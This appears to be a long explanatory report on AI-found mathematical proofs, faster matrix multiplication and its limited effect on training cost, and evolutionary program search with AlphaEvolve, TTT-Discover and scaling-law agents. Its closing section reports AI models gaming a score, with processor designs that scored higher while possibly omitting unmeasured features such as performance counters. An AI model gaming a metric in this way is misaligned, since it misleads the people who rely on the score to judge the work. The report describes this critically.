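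That supports OpenAI's statement that the proofs differ significantly, but it does not settle who deserves credit for the strategy. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story, yet the review of earlier work in OpenAI's paper mentions neither. Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the more practical question for other scientists of whether they can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished work.

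### The Unique Games Conjecture

In one kind of puzzle, every variable is an hour on a clock, and each constraint links two variables, for example by requiring one to be three hours after the other. These puzzles are called unique games because once either hour is known, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. If all the constraints can hold together, the puzzle is easy. A solver can pick an hour for one variable, follow the constraints to the others, and start again with another hour if that leads to a conflict. But if 1% of the constraints in a large puzzle are wrong, following them spreads the errors throughout.

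Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that even a very poor solution can then be extremely hard to find. Specifically, he proposed that, given enough possible values for each variable, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from one in which at most 1% can, and that the same is true for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists.

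The conjecture matters because, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse*, it implies limits for a whole range of optimization problems. One example is Max Cut, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method, semidefinite programming, always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

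OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture, along with a Lean version, in its October release. The proof's main novelty is a code, a way of writing down a value so that a spot check can detect a fake entry. The long code, a standard choice in this field, represents the i-th of k possible values by listing the i-th digit of every string of k binary digits. With three possible values, the second becomes 00110011, the middle digits of 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111.

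The spot check, called a noise test, takes a random string, flips each digit with a probability of, say, 1%, and compares the code's entries for the two strings. A genuine code records digit i of each string, so it passes 99% of the time, failing only when that digit is flipped. A fake that records whether most of the digits are ones passes only about 94% of the time when the strings are long. Researchers use this difference to build puzzles in which any good solution would reveal the answer to another hard problem.

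OpenAI's proof uses a new code, with a recursive construction and its own noise test, instead of the long code or the more compact short code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, the night the proof came out. She called the code completely new, bizarre and "alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. It relied on earlier work with no explanation of how it avoided known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant. Moshkovitz still thought that a more natural code might lead to another proof, and that people had a lot to learn from this one.

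In her messages, she also mentions proofs that establish the best possible hardness results for Max Cut and similar problems without using the conjecture. These proofs may matter more than the proof of the conjecture if researchers find them easier to understand.

Human researchers were still making progress. Dor Minzer, an expert on the conjecture at MIT, heard rumours of the AI proof on September 11. Three computer scientists then hurried to publish their own milestone, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

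### Other proofs of 2026

AI has settled problems in many fields and at many levels of difficulty. The October release also included faster methods for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform.

| Problem | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős | Google DeepMind's | Solved |
| Local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus | OpenAI's | True in every dimension; implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, on the space needed to turn a needle |
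| Exponential time hypothesis | OpenAI's | False |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Claude, working with Alpöge | True |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | OpenAI's | False; some spaces match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly |

The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers three ways to satisfy it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions in less than exponential time for clauses of any fixed length, using little memory and making no random choices. The result therefore refutes both the original hypothesis and the strong exponential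 time hypothesis, which assumes more. It does not show that 3-SAT is easy, because a running time such as 2^√n is less than exponential but still grows faster than any fixed power of n. It also does not affect NP-hardness results, such as the one for unique games.

After critics said OpenAI had bypassed peer review in its earlier release, the company tried a different way of publishing this result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand the new work. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, lead the group studying its refutation.

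The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes. Alpöge spent six weeks on the proof with an unreleased version of Claude and published it on November 20 as Lean code, with no written paper. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* reports that volunteers ran the proof through several independent checkers within a day. It also says that, in the same period, both the statement and the proof were certified by the Lean FRO, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its mathematical library. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes how others soon cut the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, and to 76,000 with extreme compression.

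A human proof may also be on the way. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before the news broke, but it still had substantial gaps at that point.

### What kind of novelty

The clearest novelty in these results is in the new constructions. The Navier–Stokes vortex and the Unique Games code are explicit objects that nobody had described before, though both also use older ideas. The Navier–Stokes paper, for instance, credits earlier work on the Euler equations with using rapid oscillations to produce a required force inside a fluid.

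Other proofs connect distant fields. Erdős asked in 1946 how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed the limit he had conjectured. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model and reported that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks, so they could evidently understand and use the connection.

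It is less clear whether any of the proofs contains a new concept. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between fields. Tao's very early impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern number theory and geometry, including the Langlands program, a vast network of links between the two. A number theorist quoted by Not Boring said that it basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years. These descriptions sound more like an extraordinary combination of existing mathematics than a new type, but a new idea could easily be hidden in so much code.

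Some mathematicians think the results are great work by any standard. Alex Kontorovich said that a person who had proved just one part of the October release, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, would have instantly won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, whose graduate work concerned a problem that OpenAI's models solved in the summer, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he felt the importance of the new results in a way he had not with the Erdős problems.

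Others object to judging mathematics by the number of problems solved. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, wrote in a comment quoted in *End of Civilization News* that the goal of research is human understanding and that ideas need years to grow. Tao fears that companies are using mathematics mainly to test their models rather than to help science, Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*.

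Both sides have a point, because they are judging different things. The proofs are new and correct whether or not anyone understands them. But mathematicians recognize a new concept mainly by using it on other problems, and they have had only weeks to try. The Unique Games code may be the best candidate for a new concept. It will count as one if people can explain why it works and reuse it elsewhere.

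### Why a theory of learning is harder

Each of these problems had already been formulated, and in some cases formulating the problem was itself a major advance. Khot's conjecture gave computer scientists a single explanation for the limits of many algorithms 24 years before anyone proved it. Defector argues that good conjectures are scarce, and that mathematicians have usually formed new ones while struggling with old ones. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks no one can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures.

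Researchers have not agreed on a formal question that a theory of learning should answer. "Why does loss fall as a power law?" can't be stated in Lean until someone defines what counts as text, a network and training. If a definition leaves out the important feature of real models, the resulting theorem will be correct but useless.

Researchers have proposed three explanations of the scaling exponents, based on the dimension of the data, the frequency of skills and the overlap of features. Agents might turn all three into theorems in an afternoon. The theorems would not contradict one another, because each would hold only under its own assumptions. Researchers would still have to train models and measure them to find out which assumptions hold for real language models.

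Physics has the same difficulty, because it takes experiments to decide between equally consistent theories. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens trying to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity from AI and failed. This is weak evidence of a permanent limit, since the Navier–Stokes work used more than 300 times as many tokens. Understanding AI says the ability behind the Riemann proof may hardly extend beyond mathematics and coding. It says the ability may also speed up AI research, because improving models is partly a mathematical problem.

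Proof search could still help with part of the work. Agents could derive from each explanation of scaling a prediction that the other explanations do not make, so that an experiment could rule one out. Researchers have already tested the skills theory this way, and the data exponent it predicts does not match the corrected measurements. Agents might also prove that, under certain assumptions, no change of a given kind, such as reordering the training text, can raise the exponent. If those assumptions were realistic, the proof would save researchers from testing thousands of variants.

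## Faster matrix multiplication and the cost of training

One of OpenAI's October results concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in training. A model found a method in which the number of operations grows more slowly with matrix size than in any earlier method. In November a model proved that no method can have a lower growth rate. Neither result has made training cheaper, because the new method is faster only on impossibly large matrices.

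### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and keeps most of its parameters in matrices. To process a batch of text, a layer stacks the lists for all the tokens into one matrix and multiplies it by a matrix of parameters. This takes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes four more. These are the six operations in the formula C ≈ 6ND, which counts only matrix arithmetic because everything else is small by comparison. If each list has 10,000 numbers, the multiplication takes about 20,000 operations for each number the layer outputs, and the steps that follow add only a handful.

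The ordinary method finds each entry of a product by multiplying a row by a column, pair by pair, and adding the results. For two n × n matrices, that takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in all. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, describes how slowly the number of operations can grow with n. It is the smallest number such that, for every τ above it, some method needs at most a constant times n^τ operations. It cannot be below 2, because the product has n² entries.

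### From 3 to 9/4

In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven, as Quanta Magazine (2021) recounts. The trick is to multiply sums and differences of entries so that the unwanted terms cancel. The top right entry of the product should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen computes it as

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

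The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. This still takes two multiplications, but each of the two products also helps to compute another entry.

The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the same method can be used to multiply the blocks. Doubling n then multiplies the number of products by seven instead of eight, so it grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives 1,073,741,824 multiplications for the ordinary method and 282,475,249 for Strassen's.

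Later researchers found larger identities that save more multiplications, and by August 2026 they had lowered the exponent to 2.371177. OpenAI's model reached 2.258 in a manuscript dated September 24, and an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in one dated October 2. The table leaves out the constant that multiplies each count.

| Method | Exponent | Operations at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 10^12 |
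| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| Best before OpenAI | 2.371 | 3 × 10^9 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10^9 |

A width of 10,000 is realistic for a large model. The matrix that holds a batch of text is much longer than it is wide, but a developer can cut it into square blocks. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) also gives a formula for rectangular matrices. For a batch of a million tokens, this formula raises the thousandfold saving to about 2,200-fold, again ignoring constant factors.

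### How the October method works

The proof starts from polynomial multiplication. Term-by-term multiplication of two polynomials with L coefficients each takes L² multiplications of coefficients, but 2L − 1 multiplications are enough.

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) rebuilt OpenAI's argument in more elementary terms. To multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, P₃, …, Pass first combines neighbours into P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, …, then multiplies each combination by A. When the results are suitably shifted and added, everything cancels except the first product, AP₁, at one end and the last product at the other. The remaining products can then be computed from AP₁ one at a time.

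The sum also has a stretch of zeros in the middle, and Pass fits part of one more product into it, tagged with a vanishingly small factor so that it does not disturb the others. In this way c multiplications give c + 2 products, one of them partial. The price is that the polynomials get slightly longer. Repeating the trick in many variables and converting the result to matrices gives an exponent of

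(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c)

The logarithm in the numerator comes from the extra length, and the one in the denominator comes from the extra products. At c = 10 the exponent is 2.367, just below the old record. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4.

OpenAI's original proof showed that such methods exist without constructing one. Pass constructed one within a month, relying heavily on OpenAI's Codex, which proposed one of the encoding steps. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, 2026) and Amanov and colleagues extended the bound from complex numbers to every number system that allows division. So mathematicians had little trouble understanding and reusing these ideas, unlike those in the Unique Games proof.

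### What the lower bound rules out

In October, the true exponent could still have been anywhere from 2 to 9/4, and many researchers hoped it was 2. Amanov and colleagues had shown only that the components of OpenAI's proof could not give an exponent below 9/4. On November 24, OpenAI published a proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that, according to Sébastien Bubeck, the model had been working on it since the October release.

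The proof considers a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to find duplicates. If ω were below 9/4, the identities behind the faster method could be used to compress many such networks into one. Repeating this would shrink them below the minimum size the paper establishes for the same task. Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value 9/4 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2.

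That minimum size may be as important as the theorem it supports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that the proof implies a lower bound for general circuits of logic gates. Checking n items for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive a. Researchers had been looking for a lower bound that grows faster than n for this kind of problem since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it. Unlike the exponent, this step has not yet been fully checked in Lean.

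The lower bound is useful mainly because it lets researchers rule out one way of lowering the exponent. Pass had pointed out that a packing with a better trade-off between extra products and extra length would bring the exponent down toward 2, but the November result means that no such packing exists. It also contradicts a September preprint in which the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed an exponent of 2. Since OpenAI has a Lean proof of the exponent, the mistake is almost certainly in Sun's construction.

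But the bound still allows much faster methods at practical sizes. OpenAI's paper also derives a limit for each size, not formalized in Lean, under which multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications and divisions. At n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method. The bound also covers only exact methods that work for all matrices. Training tolerates small errors, so developers can still use approximate products or design networks that skip many multiplications, as mixture-of-experts models do.

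### The hidden constant

A method that takes K × n^2.25 operations beats the ordinary one at n = 10,000 only if K is below 1,000. Nobody has published a value of K for OpenAI's method. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of the October release, notes that the argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass calls even the explicit version "galactic", the usual word for an algorithm that is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

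By a rough estimate from Pass's formulas, the construction needs fewer multiplications than the ordinary method only for matrices with more than 10^100 rows, even with the most favourable choice of c. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. The matrices must be this large because each round of the construction has a fixed overhead, and the gain outweighs it only if the polynomials have dozens of variables.

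Someone could find a method with a similar exponent and a far smaller constant, but the history is discouraging. Judged by its exponent alone, the previous record already saved a factor of about 330 at n = 10,000, yet developers do not train models with it. Quanta Magazine (2022) described the methods with the lowest exponents as purely theoretical because they beat Strassen's only for absurdly large matrices. Lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 adds only another factor of three at n = 10,000. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz in October said that nobody had yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

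### Obstacles on real chips

Even a small constant factor would not be enough, because operation counts leave out much of what slows a chip down. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) lists memory access, parallel computing and hardware design as further limits.

Memory access alone rules out most of the thousandfold saving. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but can move only 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices the ordinary way takes two trillion operations, counting additions, or about 2 milliseconds at full speed. Reading both matrices and writing the product moves 600 million bytes, which takes 0.18 milliseconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the multiplication would be only about 11 times faster.

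Strassen's method has the same problem. One round removes an eighth of the multiplications, which saves 0.25 milliseconds in this example. But its basic form also adds or subtracts quarter-size blocks 18 times. If the chip fetches the blocks from memory for each addition and writes back the result, the additions take about 0.8 milliseconds, and the method is slower overall. On these assumptions, the time saved equals the time added at around n = 32,000.

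Low precision is another difficulty. Developers train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which keep only two or three significant digits. Strassen's method relies on large terms cancelling exactly, so rounding can destroy a small answer. Suppose a₁₁ and b₂₂ are 1, a₁₂ is 0 and b₁₂ is 0.0001. The top right entry of the product should be 0.0001. Strassen's formula first computes 0.0001 − 1 = −0.9999, which a chip that keeps three digits rounds to −1.00. Adding 1 then gives 0. The ordinary method gets the entry right. Pass avoids rounding by using exact integers, but these get longer as the matrices grow, so the speed of short numbers is lost.

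Chip designers have also built their hardware around the ordinary method. Nvidia's training chips have special units that multiply small blocks this way, but the extra additions in Strassen's method have to run on general-purpose units that are several times slower. Developers split large matrices across many chips, which leaves each chip with smaller blocks, where fast methods save less.

Strassen's method has still had some success. In 2018 Jianyu Huang and colleagues wrote a version for Nvidia's V100 chip that does many of the additions while the data is on the chip. With 32-bit numbers, one round ran up to 11% faster than Nvidia's own software, and two rounds ran up to 19% faster. If only the multiplications took time, the gains would have been 14% and 31%. This version did not use the special units that do most of the computation in training today.

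### What cheaper multiplication would buy

If engineers overcame these obstacles and cut the arithmetic of training tenfold, close to the limit that memory sets in the H100 example, a developer could do a run ten times as large on the same budget. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that would remove only 34% of the reducible loss. A 19% speed-up, like the one Huang and colleagues measured, would remove about 3%.

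In theory, fast matrix multiplication could provide more than a one-time saving, because it saves a larger share of the work as matrices grow. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as the cube of the width, so a method with exponent 9/4 and no overhead would cut the compute for a run from about N × D to about N^(3/4) × D. The compute exponent γ would rise from 0.178 to 0.205, and halving the reducible loss would take 30 times the compute instead of 49. This would be a scale-dependent advance, but a modest one even in this ideal case, because it wouldn't reduce the amount of text a model needs.

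### Fourier transforms and long integers

Two related results concern the Fourier transform, which ordinary language models hardly use, so they have even less to do with the cost of training. The transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and the classic fast method takes about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI's October release got very slightly below that. Its November work brought the count arbitrarily close to N√(log N) and proved that, in circuits that only add weighted values, the count can't grow more slowly than that. According to Kasanmascheff, the proof shows that a smaller circuit could compute only transforms whose weights split into a part with few connections and a simple correction, and the Fourier transform's weights don't split this way. For a million samples, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the November result cuts the number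 of operations by at most a factor of four or five, ignoring constant factors.

The October release also included a way to multiply two n-digit integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which surprised experts because most had believed n log n was the limit. This method is also impractical, and it would not speed up training, because it helps only with extremely long integers and training chips multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer directly in their circuits.

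## Searching for better programs with an automatic score

OpenAI's new matrix methods are useless at realistic sizes, but language models have also improved programs that companies run every day. The verifier can give such programs a numeric score, such as their running time, instead of just accepting or rejecting them. A search can then advance in small steps, because a version that runs 1% faster is a better starting point for the next attempt.

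### The evolutionary loop

A language model edits a program, a verifier scores the new version, and a database stores it. Later prompts then build on the better versions:

```
store the starting program and its score
repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick a parent program and a few other good ones
    prompt = task + these programs + their scores
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply edit to parent
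    score  = verifier(child)
    store child and its score
return the program with the best score
```

Google DeepMind introduced this approach in December 2023 with FunSearch, which evolved short programs that construct mathematical objects. One program built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set known before then had 496. In May 2025 the company announced a successor, AlphaEvolve. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and took millions of attempts with small language models. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language, and typically needs only thousands of attempts.

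If the loop always picked the best program as the parent, the database would soon fill with near-copies of it. AlphaEvolve therefore uses two older ideas from evolutionary computing. It lets several populations evolve mostly apart, and it keeps the best program of each of several kinds. It also saves compute by running easy tests first and dropping programs that fail them. When Novikov and colleagues removed the database, so that every prompt contained the original program, the results were clearly worse for the same compute.

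The user has to supply the task description, the starting program and the scoring code. Writing good scoring code can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

Other groups soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another open version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

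### Saving one multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Using Strassen's method twice, first on blocks and then inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years, nobody had published a method that needed fewer than 49, worked for ordinary numbers and could also multiply blocks.

It did so indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. Each multiplication takes a weighted sum of entries from one matrix and multiplies it by a weighted sum from the other, and further weights determine where the product goes. A method with 48 multiplications has 2,304 weights, which must satisfy 4,096 equations. The starting program chose random weights and adjusted them step by step to reduce the errors in the equations. AlphaEvolve improved this program through 15 successive edits. Some added random noise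 to help the search escape dead ends, and others penalized weights that were far from a whole or half number. Rounding the weights then gave an exact method that a computer could check.

The score measured the fewest multiplications the program achieved and the share of random starts from which it reached that number. The second measure matters because it rewards progress long before the program breaks a record.

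Applied recursively, the method has an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method and 2.25 for OpenAI's. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the method would use about 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

Mathematicians then improved the method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers. If U, V and W are invertible matrices, then

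(UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹) = U(AB)W⁻¹

The two Vs cancel, so any method for multiplying A and B yields a family of methods with the same number of multiplications but different weights. Dumas and colleagues found a method in this family that has only ordinary fractions as weights and works in any number system that allows division by two. They note that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve, so it is less clear that AlphaEvolve was first.

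They also reduced the additions, bringing the total to about 7n^2.792 operations. The most efficient known form of Strassen's method takes about 5n^2.807, so the new method needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than six billion rows. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a more accurate version. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) starts from several of AlphaEvolve's methods to search for methods for other matrix sizes.

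Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. People had a large part in this, since the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to state them. Many gains were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal balls to touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

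### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve's prompts improve as it works, but the parameters of its language models stay fixed. TTT-Discover, short for Test-Time Training to Discover, also trains the model on its own attempts at the problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) ran it mainly with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts that build on earlier solutions, and reinforcement learning then adjusts its parameters. One run costs about $500.

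Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly the weighting favors high scores. With β = 2, an attempt that scores 3 gets 55 times the weight of one that scores 1. The system chooses which solution to build on based on the best result each has led to, with a bonus for solutions it has rarely tried.

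| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| Running time of a biology program on an H100 chip, in microseconds | 1,371 | none | 1,161 |
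| Past programming contest on geometry (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |

The gain on the minimum overlap problem is 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, but training explains only part of it. When the team sampled 25,600 independent attempts from the same model without training it, the best attempt reached 0.380906, which also beats AlphaEvolve's result.

The biology program gives a clearer picture of what training adds. It performs a core operation of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the fastest program each version found:

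| | Builds on earlier solutions | Starts afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| With training | 1,203 microseconds | 5,274 microseconds |
| Without training | 2,061 microseconds | 5,352 microseconds |

Most of the gain comes from building on earlier solutions. Training hardly helps without this, but with it, training cuts the running time by another 42%, enough to beat the best human program. The contest's organizers judged that TTT-Discover used a strategy similar to the best human one but carried it out better. On a second contest program, for DeepSeek's models, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry.

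### Faster software and smaller chips

Companies have used similar searches on the systems that run AI. Google's scheduler assigns each computing job to a machine, and a machine that runs out of memory while it still has free processors wastes those processors. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for ranking machines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

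−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms favour machines where the job would use both resources evenly. A job that takes 20% of each gives a score of −2.4, while one that takes 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory gives −4.75. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, then deployed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

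AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel here is a small program that does one operation on the chip. Chips multiply large matrices in tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile sizes. This made the kernel 23% faster on average, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of it. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, 1% more compute lowers the reducible loss by about 0.2%.

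A year later, Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing Google's chips. The financial company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. This gain was probably larger than Gemini's 1% because Google's engineers had already spent years optimizing their code.

OpenAI gives its models more freedom. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that serve OpenAI's models. The model looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. This work cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

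Sol also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. It ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model, monitored the training, and intervened when hardware failed. Token generation efficiency rose by more than 15%. This could also make training more efficient, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a huge number of attempts.

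OpenAI has also applied its models to chip design. Its engineers began using o3-mini in early 2025 on Jalapeño, the company's first in-house chip for running models. OpenAI estimates that, across the whole project, its models' proposed changes shrank the logic circuits by 13% in one main unit and 10% in another. On AMD's flagship graphics chip, the models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% over a heavily optimized design. OpenAI equates this gain with about a year of ordinary progress, achieved in under five months.

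People chose the main targets in all this work, and the checks varied with the risk:

| Change | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Google's scheduling rule | Tests on unseen workloads, then measurements in use |
| Gemini kernel | Tests on matrix shapes held back from the search |
| Faster attention code at Google | Random tests, then experts who confirmed it for all inputs |
| OpenAI's serving kernels | A tool that checks numerical correctness |
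| Jalapeño circuits | Tests of the manufactured chip |
| AMD circuits | Synopsys design tools; AMD adopted some changes for production |

OpenAI calls Sol's work autonomous but places it "within a human-led process". Sol picked some of the smaller targets itself, for instance by finding uneven workloads that engineers had overlooked. All these gains are constant factors, so they don't change the slope of the scaling law.

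### Searching for scaling laws

A scaling law can also be written as a short program that takes the sizes of a model and its training data and returns a predicted loss. In *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (2025), Haowei Lin and colleagues used evolutionary search to look for such programs. They gathered more than 5,000 training experiments from earlier papers and built eight tasks from them, on questions such as how loss depends on a model's vocabulary size or number of experts. In each task, an agent gets the results of smaller runs and must find a formula that predicts the results of larger runs it has not seen.

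Their agent, SLDAgent, evolves the formula together with the code that fits its constants. It needs both because a poor fit, like DeepMind's first fit of the Chinchilla formula, can make a good formula look bad. The resulting formulas predicted the larger runs better than the formulas human researchers had published for the same problems.

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Lin, tested eight newer agent systems on 30 harder tasks. It scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the hidden results, and negative for worse ones. With all the smaller runs available, the systems' median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.46 for a standard power law. This comparison favours the agents because the team had kept only tasks on which the power law did poorly.

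In practice, researchers also have to decide which experiments to spend compute on. When Meng and colleagues made the agents spend the compute each result had originally required, the median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. Nearly a third of the runs predicted no better than the average or failed to produce a usable formula. The agents tended to choose experiments that used little compute. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose eight results for each of four low-compute groups of image models and two small-scale results for each of 14 other groups. It then assumed that one exponent applied to every group, and scored −10.8. The 14 groups with only two results each produced 96% of the error. A few larger runs in those groups could have tested the assumption.

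The models' scores depended more on what they bought than on how much they spent. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest median score, with purchases that typically cost 4% as much as the full set. DeepSeek V4 Flash spent over four times as much as Claude and came last.

Even an accurate formula doesn't explain why loss falls. Take two invented laws for compute C, measured in multiples of the smallest run:

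- L = 1.8 + 0.5/C^0.178
- L = 1.6 + 0.7/C^0.111

From the smallest run to one 100 times as large, the two fitted curves never differ by more than about 0.01, a gap that noise could easily hide. At a million times the smallest run, the first curve gives a loss of 1.84 and the second gives 1.75. The curves also imply different loss floors, so a good fit cannot establish how much improvement is possible, let alone what sets the exponent.

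SLDAgent's formulas are therefore closer to Boyle's law than to the kinetic theory of gases. They could still help in finding a theory, since a theory must account for any formula that holds across many kinds of model. But for a formula to count as an explanation, researchers would need to calculate its constants from a feature they had measured separately, such as how often different skills appear in the text. The formula should also predict what happens when they change that feature.

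### Where the search breaks down

An agent can raise a score without improving what people care about. This probably happened when OpenAI tested its models on two small open-source processors, scoring each design by how many instructions it could execute per second. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI points out that the new designs could omit features the score didn't measure, such as performance counters. In biology, TTT-Discover beat the standard method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, but an MIT reviewer warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insights.

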